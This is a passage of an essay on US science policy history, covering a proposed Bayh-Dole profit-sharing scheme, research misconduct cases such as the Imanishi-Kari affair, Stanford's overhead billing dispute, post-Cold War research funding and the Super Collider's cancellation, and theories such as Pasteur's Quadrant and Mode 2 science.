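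In *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (2026), the engineer and policy scholar Thomas Woodson proposed a different way of sharing profits, in which the government would collect from successful companies in three stages. A start-up would pay nothing until it had recovered its initial costs, such as patent fees and laboratory work. It would then pay perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of its net profits until it had repaid some multiple of the original public investment. If its revenue passed a threshold such as $500 million a year, it would pay about 20 per cent of its profits. The payments would end when the initial patents expired.

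Under Woodson's proposal, a company based on $2 million of federal research might have to repay three times that amount. Once it had recovered its own costs, it would pay 10 per cent of its profit, so with $20 million a year in profit it would repay the $6 million in three years. If its annual profit later grew to $150 million, it would pay $30 million a year. The money would go into a science dividend fund, which could support research, build shared facilities or make payments to taxpayers.

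Woodson expects critics to say that the plan would discourage investment, give officials too much power and ignore the taxes companies already pay. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, calls managing federal research like a government venture fund a "profoundly bad idea". Woodson answers that young companies would still get their patents free. That would protect them while they are small, but investors in start-ups accept many failures in the hope of one enormous success, and his highest charge would fall on that success.

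The plan would also require officials to decide how much of a company's profit came from federal research. Woodson gives the examples of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda and Google's PageRank, its original method of ranking web pages. Google's profits also depend on its advertising business, its data centres and decades of later engineering. Isenson's teams could not divide the credit in this way for a single missile. Officials would have to estimate the contribution of federal research to Google's profits every year, and the company's lawyers would dispute the estimates.

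## Misconduct, overhead charges and the end of trust, 1981 to 2000

Patents gave Congress a way to measure the productivity of research, but a series of scandals in the same years made some members doubt its honesty. *Congressional Activities Regarding Misconduct and Integrity in Science* (Gold 1993) describes four cases in biomedical research that made headlines in 1980. Elias Alsabti, who had invented his credentials, allegedly plagiarised almost 60 papers while working at half a dozen American research centres. Marc Strauss of Boston University allegedly falsified patients' records to get them into clinical trials. Vijay Soman of Yale allegedly made up data and copied from a rival's paper, and John Long of Massachusetts General Hospital admitted fabricating data in research on Hodgkin's disease.

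On 31 March 1981 a House subcommittee under Albert Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, held a hearing on these cases. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, testified that the press had "grossly exaggerated" the problem. When misconduct occurred, he said, science dealt with it in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode" that made detection inevitable. Gore replied that the problem persisted partly because senior scientists were reluctant to take it seriously. Some members suggested that scientists who committed fraud should go to jail or repay the money.

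Handler had some reason to be confident, since scientists who try to build on a false result often find that it is wrong. But this can take years, and it does little to expose plagiarism, because a stolen result may be true. The Office of Research Integrity, which now oversees such cases, counts about a dozen that became public between 1974 and 1981. The small number could mean that fraud was rare or that few people were looking for it. Nobody had audited enough papers to know, and witnesses at another House hearing were still discussing such an audit in 1989.

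### The law of 1985

Gore's committee had no legislative authority over NIH and decided to wait. In 1985 Congress passed the Health Research Extension Act over the veto of President Reagan, who complained of "undue political control" over research decisions. The Act required any institution that wanted federal money for biomedical or behavioural research to assure the government that it had a procedure for reviewing reports of fraud, and to report any substantial investigation. Universities would still investigate their own scientists, an approach Congress borrowed from the local boards that approve research on human subjects under federal rules.

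The government took until August 1989 to issue the final regulations. Meanwhile, two NIH scientists, Walter Stewart and Ned Feder, examined 109 publications by John Darsee, a heart researcher at Emory and Harvard who had fabricated data. They argued that his co-authors and reviewers should have been more vigilant. Editors feared libel suits, so the study did not appear until January 1987.

In 1988 the health department's inspector general reported that only 22 per cent of the institutions receiving its research grants had misconduct procedures. NIH answered that these institutions received 88 per cent of the money. The inspector general also suggested spot audits of scientific data, and a draft bill by Representatives John Dingell and Henry Waxman would have authorised random audits. Robert Rosenzweig, the president of the Association of American Universities, said passing it "would have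 been a calamity for the science community". Nobody formally introduced the bill. In March 1989 the health department instead set up the Office of Scientific Integrity inside NIH, and a second office outside NIH to review its work.

### The Baltimore case

Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was by then investigating a paper published in the journal *Cell* in April 1986. Its authors included Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at MIT, and David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who ran another laboratory there. They reported that adding an antibody gene from one strain of mice to another strain changed the antibodies that the second strain's own genes produced. The dispute became known as the Baltimore case, although the charges were against Imanishi-Kari.

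The dispute began in May 1986, when Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 pages in a colleague's notebook that seemed inconsistent with the paper. She took them to immunologists at Tufts University and then to MIT. She did not allege fraud at this point, and reviewers at both universities decided that the matter was an ordinary disagreement about how to interpret data. In January 1989 a panel of three scientists appointed by NIH reported errors serious enough to need correction, but no misconduct.

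Dingell had held his first hearing in April 1988, before the panel reported. O'Toole testified about her concerns and her trouble finding another research job. The Scientist's *Dingell Hearings on Science Fraud* (1989) compared the 1988 hearings to a "kangaroo court". After the first hearing, Dingell asked the Secret Service to examine the laboratory's notebooks. At a hearing in May 1990, its experts said that up to a third of the instrument printouts in one of Imanishi-Kari's notebooks were not from the dates she claimed. She had declined to testify, and nobody at the hearing questioned the experts on her behalf.

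NIH reopened its investigation in May 1989. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges, but in October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity, which had replaced the two earlier offices, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated and falsified data. The government proposed to bar her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

Imanishi-Kari appealed to a panel of two members of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board and an independent scientist. The panel heard evidence for 28 days, examined more than 70 original notebooks, and in June 1996 rejected every charge. The board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) notes that the appeal was her first chance to cross-examine the witnesses against her.

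The forensic evidence failed mainly because the examiners assumed that Imanishi-Kari had written each notebook page in order at the time of the experiment. She had assembled the pages over many months and bound them much later, so pages out of order proved little. The office also had statistical evidence that some numbers did not look random, but it never showed that genuine data from these experiments should look random. One of its statisticians said he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

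The panel also found it hard to see a motive. Most of the supposedly fabricated data were not in the paper, and many of the suspect pages contained results that did nothing to support it. Someone hiding a fraud would have been unlikely to hire O'Toole to extend the work and give her access to the notebook.

The panel did, however, call the paper "rife with errors of all sorts". It found some that nobody had pointed out in ten years of reviews, and blamed the authors, the colleagues who had read drafts (O'Toole among them) and the journal's reviewers. It concluded that the office had not shown fraud to be more likely than not, and acknowledged that no hearing could completely rule out wrongdoing.

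The conclusion that the universities and the first NIH panel reached on fraud was thus eventually upheld, but the case does not vindicate Handler's view of self-correction. Peer reviewers had approved a careless paper, and O'Toole had been right that it contained errors. She told Dingell's committee that she was astonished by "the universal attitude that it didn't have to be corrected". Junior researchers who saw what happened to her would have had good reason to keep quiet.

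Dingell drew attention to that problem and used Congress's power to obtain records that O'Toole could not demand. But a hearing without a defence was a bad place to decide whether laboratory data were genuine. Imanishi-Kari had offered to let doubters repeat the experiments in her laboratory, and the appeals panel knew of nobody who had accepted. Repeating them could not have shown when she wrote her notes, but it would have tested the science, which neither the Secret Service nor the committee was equipped to do.

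### How a misconduct case works

The Office of Research Integrity dates from 1992, and a 1993 law made it independent of the agencies that fund research. In its early cases, the office used a 1989 definition of misconduct that covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept. The last category was so vague that it could threaten someone whose methods were merely unusual. A federal government-wide definition published in December 2000 dropped that category.

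Fabrication means making up data or results, and falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or data so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means using other people's ideas, results or words without proper credit. Honest error is not misconduct, so neither the careless mistakes in the *Cell* paper nor a result that other laboratories fail to reproduce would qualify.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) contains the current rules, which apply to allegations that institutions have received since 1 January 2026. Suppose a junior researcher tells her university that her supervisor altered an image in a paper based on NIH-funded research. The university's research integrity officer first assesses whether the allegation fits the definition of research misconduct, involves federally supported work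 and is specific enough to check. If so, the university secures the laboratory's records, if possible by the time the supervisor hears of the complaint.

The university then holds an inquiry to see whether the allegation may have substance. It now has 90 days for this stage, up from 60, and cannot find anyone guilty at this point. If the allegation passes this stage, the university must begin a full investigation within 30 days and finish it within 180, unless the office grants an extension. The investigators must interview the supervisor, the accuser and other relevant witnesses. The supervisor receives transcripts but may not attend the other interviews.

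To find misconduct, the university must show three things:

- The conduct departed significantly from accepted practice.
- The supervisor acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The allegation is more likely true than not.

The rules generally cover only the six years before the allegation, but an older offence can count if the supervisor has since reused or cited the disputed material. The university sends its file to the Office of Research Integrity, which can ask for more work, close the case or make its own finding. The office lost its power to carry out original investigations after a reorganisation announced in 1999, which gave any federal fact-finding to the department's inspector general.

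Before the new rules, an accused scientist could appeal through a fresh hearing with witnesses, much like the one that cleared Imanishi-Kari. Now an administrative law judge reviews the written record and decides whether the office's findings are reasonable and free of significant error. HHS agreed with a commenter that earlier stages give scientists enough protection. The change should make appeals quicker, but it would be a serious loss in a case like hers, where the government's experts looked much less convincing after cross-examination. Proposals to bar a scientist from federal funding follow separate rules.

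### Stanford's overhead

Dingell was also interested in how universities spent research money. Each university negotiates a rate with the government for its indirect costs, set as a percentage of direct costs such as salaries and chemicals. According to GAO, Stanford's rate rose from 58 per cent in 1980 to 74 per cent in 1990, so $100 of eligible direct costs brought in another $74 for overhead. *Technically Allowed* (2019), a history of the affair, reports that the increases frustrated Stanford's own professors.

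In 1990 Paul Biddle, the Office of Naval Research's representative at Stanford, alleged that the university had greatly overcharged the government. Estimates of the overcharge for the 1980s reached $200 million. At a hearing in March 1991, Dingell's subcommittee asked about bills for flowers, silverware, cedar closet liners, a yacht and the university president's wedding reception. Dingell called it "a story of excess and arrogance", as reported in the Deseret News article *House panel investigates billings by Stanford*.

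These items were embarrassing, but they did not cost much. The yacht belonged to the student sailing programme, and Stanford had mistakenly charged for its depreciation. GAO found $3.6 million in unallowable or inappropriate charges, of which the government had paid almost $1 million. In May 1991 Stanford repaid $1,030,117, including $533,238 for costs it still considered allowable, mostly for university houses. The Harvard Crimson reported that 17 other universities had admitted improper bills, and that Harvard would withdraw $500,000 from its claim for the year.

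The much larger estimate depended on agreements that Stanford and the navy had signed on dividing the costs of utilities, libraries and administration. Biddle argued that these agreements were invalid. The navy cancelled them in April 1991 and cut Stanford's rate. The Los Angeles Times' *$924,517 Refund Sent to Government* reported that the cut might cost the university $23 million. Donald Kennedy, Stanford's president, announced his resignation that July.

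The two sides settled in October 1994. The navy accepted that the agreements had been valid and said it had no claim for fraud. Stanford paid another $1.2 million to close the accounts for 1981 to 1992 and dropped its own claims that the government had underpaid it. Stanford University News Service (1994) presented this as proof that the university had done nothing wrong. But GAO had found that several of the agreements rested on questionable assumptions and charged more to research than the government's standard method would have. Government officials had signed these agreements, which could be valid and still be bad for taxpayers.

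The affair also showed how expensive monitoring can be. As many as 30 government auditors worked on Stanford's books at one point, and the university spent more than $25 million on outside accountants and consultants. The repayment and the settlement totaled about $2.2 million. The government probably saved more by paying Stanford a lower overhead rate, but it could have negotiated one without auditing individual purchases such as the president's flowers.

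In October 1991 the White House budget office adopted a simpler method of control, capping the administrative part of overhead at 26 per cent of eligible direct costs and leaving the part for buildings and other facilities uncapped. A university that spent $34 on administration and $40 on facilities for every $100 of eligible direct costs could now recover $66 instead of $74. The government no longer needed to check whether administrative costs above the cap were justified, but a university had to pay those costs itself even if it had reported them honestly. In 2025 NIH tried to impose a much lower limit on all overhead.

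### Guston's case that the contract ended

Guston argued in Issues in Science and Technology that the social contract ended about 1980, when Congress stopped taking researchers' integrity and productivity on trust. Under the arrangement that followed, which he called collaborative assurance, integrity offices monitored researchers' honesty and patent rights rewarded their productivity.

He calls the new bodies boundary organizations because they operate between politics and science, employ both scientists and non-scientists, and produce something that each side can use. The Office of Research Integrity reassures politicians that somebody is dealing with fraud and protects scientists from politicians who might otherwise investigate them directly. He also counts technology transfer offices as boundary organizations.

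Guston wanted more such organizations, with broader ideas of integrity and productivity. His model was the Health Effects Institute, which the federal government and the car industry support jointly. Its research on air pollution is useful to regulators, and neither side can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. He also suggested involving the public more in peer review and modeling health and environmental science on agricultural extension services, which bring research to farmers. He thought calls for a new social contract distracted from this work, because they asked the public to renew its faith in science without asking scientists to demonstrate anything.

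The Office of Scientific Integrity did not protect scientists from politicians at first. It was more than a year old when Dingell questioned its deputy director in public about the Imanishi-Kari case, which was still open.

The Office of Research Integrity also handles few cases. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it received 446 allegations in 2025 and closed 127 cases in which a university had completed an investigation, making its own finding of misconduct in two of them. Martin and Merrill (2026) report six findings from 713 allegations in 2024. Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025) puts the usual number at about ten a year. The 2025 total was the lowest since at least 2006, but there were staff cuts across the department that year, so the low total is weak evidence that scientists had become more honest.

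Federal findings, however, understate how much misconduct the system catches. In 82 of the 127 cases, the university had found misconduct but the office declined to pursue it, either because a separate federal finding was unwarranted or because the university's own penalties were enough. With the two federal findings, that makes 84 confirmed cases, about two thirds of the total. The office keeps records for more than 6,000 institutions, including about 1,130 universities and colleges. Even if all 84 cases came from universities and colleges, each would have a confirmed case only about once every 13 years on average.

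Such figures show that the system is small and mostly responds to complaints. They do not show how likely a cheat is to be caught, because nobody knows how many cheats there are. The government checks that a university has a procedure and reviews how the university used it, but does not carry out the routine data inspections that the inspector general proposed in 1988. Detection still depends largely on colleagues like O'Toole. Penalties have become more formal and probably more severe, but a university must still decide whether to expose one of its own scientists when doing so will somewhat damage its reputation.

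Guston is therefore right that trust alone no longer governed the relationship, but "replaced" is too strong, because the government moved much of its trust from individual scientists to the universities that employed them.

Guston's date is also too early for the half of his argument about integrity. The patent law passed in 1980, but Congress did not require misconduct procedures until 1985, and the first integrity office opened in 1989. In the summary of his book chapter, Guston dates the end of the arrangement more loosely to the 1980s. Either date supports his main historical point that Congress began to demand proof of integrity and productivity before the Cold War ended. The Soviet collapse could not have caused that change, though it did remove one of Congress's main reasons for funding the research.

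## Funding science without a Soviet threat, 1989 to 1998

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in *What Society Will Expect from the Future Research Community* that Americans had been "rich and scared" during the Cold War. They wanted science to protect them, and they seldom asked what else the money could buy. By the early 1990s the United States had a large federal deficit and no enemy comparable to the Soviet Union.

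### Which research lost money

Total defence spending fell from 6 per cent of the economy in 1986 to 3 per cent in 1998, according to *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025). Federal spending on defence research and development fell somewhat less steeply, from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent. The yearly amounts below come from *Federal Research and Development* (Knezo, 2001), a report for the Congressional Research Service. They are in billions of dollars at 2000 prices, and the defence and civilian columns already include basic research.

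| Fiscal year | Defence | Civilian | Basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 52.9 | 28.9 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 50.3 | 31.2 | 13.8 |
| 1991 | 47.8 | 33.6 | 14.7 |
| 1992 | 47.7 | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| 1993 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| 1994 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 15.1 |
| 1995 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 14.9 |
| 1996 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| 1997 | 41.7 | 35.3 | 15.6 |
| 1998 | 41.7 | 36.4 | 16.0 |
| 2001 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 20.8 |

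Defence research funding peaked at $54.4 billion in fiscal 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and was a quarter lower by 1996. Nearly 40 per cent of that drop came in fiscal 1994, the first year for which President Bill Clinton proposed the budget. Civilian research funding grew by about a quarter between 1989 and 1998, though it dipped in the middle of the decade while Congress and the president were trying to reduce the deficit.

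The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) shows that federal spending on development fell by 18 per cent after inflation between 1989 and 1998. Spending on basic research grew by 18 per cent over the same period. It escaped the defence cuts because most defence research money pays for development.

Federal support for some fields nevertheless fell sharply. The National Research Council's *Trends in Federal Support of Research and Graduate Education* (2001) compared inflation-adjusted federal support for 22 fields in 1993 and 1999, and found that seven received less in 1999. Support fell by 29 per cent in electrical engineering, 26 per cent in chemical engineering, 25 per cent in physics and 13 per cent in chemistry. Mechanical engineering had a reported loss of 54 per cent, or about 44 per cent after allowing for a change in how the NSF classified its grants.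 Geology and astronomy also lost funding. Biology, medicine, oceanography and computer science each gained more than 20 per cent.

Dependence on the military explains part of this pattern. The Defense Department cut its support for research by 22 per cent over these years, and in 1993 it had provided 82 per cent of federal money for electrical engineering research. But it had also provided 57 per cent of the money for computer science, which it did not cut, and the Energy Department more than quadrupled its support for that field. Both departments cut physics. The Energy Department, its main sponsor, reduced its support by $461 million, and the Defense Department reduced its support by 58 per cent.

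Isenson had wanted every field to have several sponsors, but that gives little protection when they all cut at once. The National Research Council found little evidence that agencies adjusted their budgets to make up for one another's cuts. But universities fared better than other laboratories. Federal support for their electrical engineering research fell by 12 per cent, less than half the overall loss.

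### What an earlier military retreat did to universities

Budget figures do not show what happened to the scientists or their discoveries. The best evidence comes from the 1970s, when the military withdrew from universities on a much larger scale. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the consequences of that withdrawal. Its introduction, as quoted in the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, reports that the Defense Department's university research contracts fell by nearly 70 per cent in real terms between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

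The value of the contracts is a better measure of what universities lost than Kevles's figures for the military's share of basic research, which look less bleak.

Gross and his colleagues used an old NSF register of scientists to identify who had military funding in 1970. They combined it with about a dozen other sources, including grant records, publications and patents, mostly from 1960 to 1990. They compared universities, fields and individuals that had depended heavily on the military with those that had not.

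Publications and PhD training declined where dependence on military funding had been greatest. Early-career scientists with military funding became more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some of them patented more, but nationally, science-based innovation declined in the most exposed technologies. The American lead also narrowed in fields the military had supported.

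The comparison cannot measure the total loss to American science, because money and talented students may have moved from physics into fields such as biology and produced discoveries there. The international comparison helps only partly, since European and Japanese science was catching up anyway. But the finding on weapons is hard to explain by such moves between fields. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science at first became more common, perhaps because scientists had moved to companies, and then went into a long decline. Because of that early rise, an official who judged the cuts after five years might have thought them a success.

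The cuts of the 1990s were much smaller, so any damage they did was probably smaller as well. That damage, too, might have taken a decade or more to appear.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

High-energy physics lost its largest project, the Superconducting Super Collider, which was to accelerate protons around a 54-mile underground ring at Waxahachie, Texas, and collide them to help explain why particles have mass. Its designers chose an energy of 40 trillion electronvolts so that physicists would find the answer even if the relevant particles were very heavy. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, historians of the project, report that a panel of physicists endorsed the choice unanimously, although it added billions to the cost.

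When officials presented the plan for the Superconducting Super Collider to President Reagan in January 1987, they estimated that it would cost $4.4 billion. They also told him that Europe led the field and that the Soviet Union was gaining ground, according to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*. The estimate rose to $8.3 billion by June 1992 and $11 billion by the autumn of 1993. General inflation, at about 25% over those years, would have raised the first estimate to only about $5.4 billion.

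The House authorised the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in May 1990 by 309 votes to 109. In June 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to end the project, but the Senate voted 62 to 32 that August to continue it. The House again voted to end it in June 1993, by 280 to 150, and in September the Senate again voted to continue it, by 57 to 42. The dispute then went to negotiators from both chambers. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to end the project (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993), and they did.

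Clinton signed the bill that ended the super collider project and called the decision "a serious loss", according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). The government had spent about $2 billion and built a fifth of the machine. The $640 million that the bill had set aside for that year's construction went towards shutting the project down.

The physicist Michael Riordan has stressed different causes of the Superconducting Super Collider's cancellation at different times. In *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000), he emphasized how the end of the Cold War changed both views of the deficit and the priorities of science policy. In "A Bridge Too Far" (*Physics Today*, 2016), he argued that the project was beyond the management capacity of American high-energy physicists, and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable.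 Critics in Congress and government auditors often pointed out that the laboratory lacked a fully validated system for controlling costs and schedules.

These causes are hard to separate using the votes. The House approved the collider by a large majority six months after the Berlin Wall fell, so that event alone did not turn members against it. It first voted to cancel the project six months after the Soviet Union dissolved, but by then the estimated cost had nearly doubled. Over the following year, the project lost another 31 supporters in the House. The Soviet Union had dissolved before the first vote to cancel, so the rising cost, the deficit and the many new members elected in 1992 are more likely explanations for this later loss.

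Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who led the opposition, told the House that the vote "in one word, is about money, and a lot of it". He said members would worry less about such projects without a $300 billion deficit. But the House had spared another expensive project, the space station, by a single vote that same week, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The station had foreign partners, whereas the collider had failed to attract major foreign contributions. Europe's Large Hadron Collider also went over budget, eventually costing more than $10 billion, but it survived because several countries shared the bill and its managers kept their support. In 2012 it found the Higgs boson, the particle the Texas collider was mainly meant to look for.

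Cost overruns and poor management were probably more direct causes of the Superconducting Super Collider's cancellation than the end of the Cold War. But members of Congress might have forgiven these problems if the country had still faced a Soviet rival, as they had forgiven the cost of much else during the Cold War. Instead, the collider had to compete with other uses of the money, including other science. The $640 million requested for 1994 was equivalent to more than a quarter of the NSF's research budget that year, so scientists in other fields whose grant proposals had been rejected had reason to welcome the cancellation.

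### What Congress and the White House asked for

George Brown, who chaired the House science committee until 1995, supported research but thought scientists claimed too much for it. *Beyond Basic and Applied* (Pielke and Byerly, 1998) quotes his 1992 complaint that the path from discovery to benefit "is neither certain nor straight". He wanted the research system to change with society's goals, but he did not want politicians to choose which laboratories got funding. He therefore campaigned against earmarks, which appropriations committees used to direct money to particular universities, often without competition. Earmarks for universities reached $763 million in fiscal 1993 and fell for the next three years. They then rose again, passing $1 billion in fiscal 2000.

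Senator Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, had more direct power over the NSF because she chaired the subcommittee that wrote its budget. In 1993 she called for "strategic research" aimed at national goals, and the Senate Appropriations Committee, in its report on that year's bill, asked that at least 60 per cent of the agency's research be of this kind. This was potentially a bigger change for an agency devoted mainly to basic research than the Mansfield Amendment had been for the military. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, agreed with her, saying that the purpose of federal science was "not to see that every potential researcher could receive a federal grant".

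The NSF and NIH responded by emphasising strategic research more, but the demand for it did not last. It relied on officials to decide what counted as strategic, and a study of superconductors could qualify by mentioning an application such as power lines. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and Mikulski lost her chair. Some leaders of the new majority wanted to abolish the government's technology programmes, which they thought companies should pay for themselves, but they regarded basic research as a proper job for government.

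One demand did become law through the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which required every agency, including those that fund research, to set long-term goals and yearly targets and to report whether it had met them. Agencies objected that discoveries cannot be scheduled, and the act let them describe their results in words where numbers would not work. Their first performance reports reached Congress in 2000. The act gave legislators more reports about research but did not solve the problem of measuring it. The chair of a National Research Council committee saw "a large chasm" between asking for performance measures and getting reliable ones.

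In *Science in the National Interest* (1994), the Clinton administration promised to support both long-range research and research aimed at nearer "strategic goals", to raise civilian research spending, and to strengthen the links between basic science and national needs. It also wanted total American spending on research and development, public and private, to reach 3 per cent of the economy, although Congress controlled the federal part of that money and neither Congress nor the president controlled the rest. By 2000 total spending was about $264 billion, or roughly 2.6 per cent of the economy, and most of the growth had come from industry. Knezo reports that the federal government's share of the total had fallen to 27 per cent.

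Vernon Ehlers, a physicist and Republican congressman from Michigan, wrote a report on science policy at the request of House leaders. *Unlocking Our Future* appeared in September 1998 and recommended continued federal support for basic research, more partnerships with industry, better science education and better use of science in government decisions. Two weeks later the House passed a nonbinding resolution that the report should be a framework for its future discussions of science. Universities generally praised the report, though some critics noted that it neglected the social sciences and proposed no major change in how the government funded research. In 2000 the Senate passed a bill that would have required minimum increases in research spending and a single coordinated research budget, but it did not become law.

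### What scholars and scientists proposed

Outside government, European scholars described the same change as Mode 2 and post-normal science, and Daniel Sarewitz's 1996 book argued for tying science to missions. Roger Pielke Jr. and Radford Byerly, a former chief of staff of the House science committee, attacked the assumptions of the old contract. They compared the linear model to a reservoir into which scientists pour knowledge without worrying about its uses, and from which society draws what it needs.

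Pielke and Byerly found several problems with the reservoir model. Technology can also advance science, as when space technology made new kinds of astronomy possible. Research driven by curiosity may produce knowledge that nobody needs, or produce useful knowledge too late. And if benefits depend on somebody finding the useful knowledge and applying it, adding more knowledge will not necessarily increase them. They added that America's prosperity might have paid for its science, rather than resulted from it. Their argument is persuasive against the view that benefits rise in proportion to spending, but it does not show that a smaller reservoir would serve just as well.

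They asked scientists to take four steps:

- Accept that the old arrangement is changing, and stop defending it.
- Separate the discussion from the current year's budget.
- Collect evidence on how research actually benefits society, instead of relying on Bush's word.
- Start negotiating new terms, trying them out in research, teaching and testimony to Congress.

For example, the government had funded climate models on the promise that better predictions would lead to better policy. Pielke and Byerly doubted this, and thought research should instead draw attention to possible problems, help design a range of policies and check how well they worked. Jamieson had drawn a similar lesson from a federal programme on acid rain, which spent $600 million over ten years and disappointed the policymakers who had wanted the science to determine their decisions.

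The four steps describe how to negotiate a new contract but include little about its terms. Pielke and Byerly openly marked the new model of how science benefits society "to be determined" in their chart of the old and new contracts, which left legislators with no proposal to vote on.

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Donald Stokes proposed classifying research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it has a practical use in view, rather than placing it on a single line from basic to applied.

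| | No practical use in view | Practical use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes and fermentation |
| **Does not seek it** | Recording birds' markings for a field guide | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Pasteur wanted to help brewers and winemakers whose products spoiled, and in doing so he helped to found microbiology. Under the old scheme, this work would have to be called basic or applied, or split between the two. Stokes's scheme also has a place for the military research on electrons in solids, which could be both directed and fundamental, and which Hindsight and TRACES might have classified differently. Stokes observed that scientists tended to hear a call for strategic research as a call for purely applied work. They might have found Mikulski's demand less alarming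 if she had asked for more research like Pasteur's.

Pielke and Byerly thought the scheme showed that good science and practical aims were compatible, but did not point to specific policies. The scheme also sorts projects by motive, so an applicant seeking money for work like Pasteur's can add a paragraph about uses to a proposal for work like Bohr's.

Jane Lubchenco's contract was more specific about what scientists should do. In her 1997 address, published in *Science* in January 1998, she argued that people had transformed between a third and a half of the planet's land and were using more than half of its accessible fresh water. In exchange for public support, scientists would work on society's most urgent needs in proportion to their importance, tell the public and officials what they learned, and exercise judgement and humility.

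This promise was more specific than the vague benefits of the old contract. But Lubchenco had also decided which needs were most urgent, and many members of Congress disagreed with her about the environment. Margonelli writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the new contract included the scientific community's own "aspirations (and politics)".

### Why funding recovered without a new contract

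Nobody could have accepted these offers on the public's behalf, because dozens of committees and agencies shared control of research and none could bind the others. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences recommended that Congress consider the research budget as a whole before dividing it up, but Congress continued to handle it in pieces. The proposals that McNie counted all came from the scientific side, so they were closer to opening bids than to agreements, and even that side was not united. In 1993 the Academy had proposed its own goal, that the United States should be among the world leaders in every major field. Pielke and Byerly regarded later advice of this kind as a request for guaranteed funding.

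Scientists also lost their main reason to bargain, which was the threat of deep budget cuts. A 1995 congressional budget plan would have cut civilian research funding by 32.9 per cent after inflation by 2002, according to Sternberg's *Resolution on Nondefense R&D for the years 1995 to 2002*. Congress never made the cut. A growing economy turned the deficit into a surplus, and Congress began to give research more than the president requested. It used emergency spending rules to get round its own budget limits in fiscal 1999 and 2000, then raised the limits for 2001. Civilian research funding was 24 per cent higher that year than in 1995.

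Legislators still needed reasons to vote for the money. Clinton's economic advisers offered one, estimating that research returned an average of 50 per cent a year to society, although critics disputed the link between public research and growth. Health was easier to explain to voters. In fiscal 1999 Congress set out to double NIH's budget in five years, with increases of about 15 per cent a year. NIH accounted for about $3.5 billion of the $5 billion increase in yearly spending on basic research between 1993 and 2001.

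The recovery in dollars was therefore uneven, and federal research and development spending still fell as a share of the economy, from 1.1 per cent in 1993 to about 0.8 per cent in 2001. NIH's research budget grew by 72 per cent after inflation over those years, while the Energy Department's fell by 7 per cent. At the end of the decade, physicists, chemists and engineers asked Congress to raise their budgets as fast as biologists'.

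## Mode 2 and post-normal science

Lubchenco wanted scientists to work on different problems, and Stokes wanted officials to classify research differently. Mode 2 and post-normal science, two theories from the early 1990s, were broader claims that research itself had changed. If they were right, the old bargain covered a shrinking part of science, because it depended on university scientists choosing their own problems and judging one another's answers.

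### The five features of Mode 2

Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues (1994), in *The New Production of Knowledge*, used the name Mode 1 for research in which members of an academic discipline choose the problems, solve them and judge the solutions. They thought another way of working, Mode 2, was developing alongside it. Mode 2 had five features, which an imaginary study of childhood asthma in a port city can illustrate.

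Mode 2 research takes place in what they called a context of application. A chemist working in Mode 1 might study how soot forms in diesel engines because other chemists find the question interesting, and somebody may use the answer later. The asthma study would begin with an intended use, and the city's health department, the port company and local parents would negotiate over what they needed to know, such as which sources of smoke to deal with first. The work could still produce basic findings, perhaps about how soot damages the lungs.

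Mode 2 is also transdisciplinary, whereas Mode 1 stays within a discipline. The study would need chemists, lung specialists, traffic engineers and economists, who would together have to develop a method that belonged to none of their fields, such as a street-by-street map linking the exhaust from ships and lorries to hospital visits. They would learn the results as they worked and spread the method mainly by taking it to the next port.

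Gibbons and colleagues called the third feature heterogeneity and organisational diversity. Mode 1 research happens mostly in universities, which have lasting departments and ranks. A hospital, a consultancy, a government laboratory and a residents' group might join the asthma study, with money from several sources. The team would break up when the work was done.

Mode 2 research is also socially accountable and reflexive. Scientists consider its social effects from the start and try to see the problem from the standpoint of everyone involved, whereas scientists in Mode 1 tend to consider social effects only after they have the results, if at all. For example, rerouting lorries would move the exhaust to another neighbourhood, so the team would have to think about that neighbourhood when deciding what to measure.

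The last feature is quality control. Mode 1 relies on peer review within the discipline. In Mode 2, reviewers also ask whether a solution is affordable, competitive and acceptable to the public, so a statistically excellent study might count as poor work if its only recommendation was to close the port. Gibbons and colleagues acknowledged the fear that wider review would be weaker. They replied that it need not be, which is true but gives a funder little assurance.

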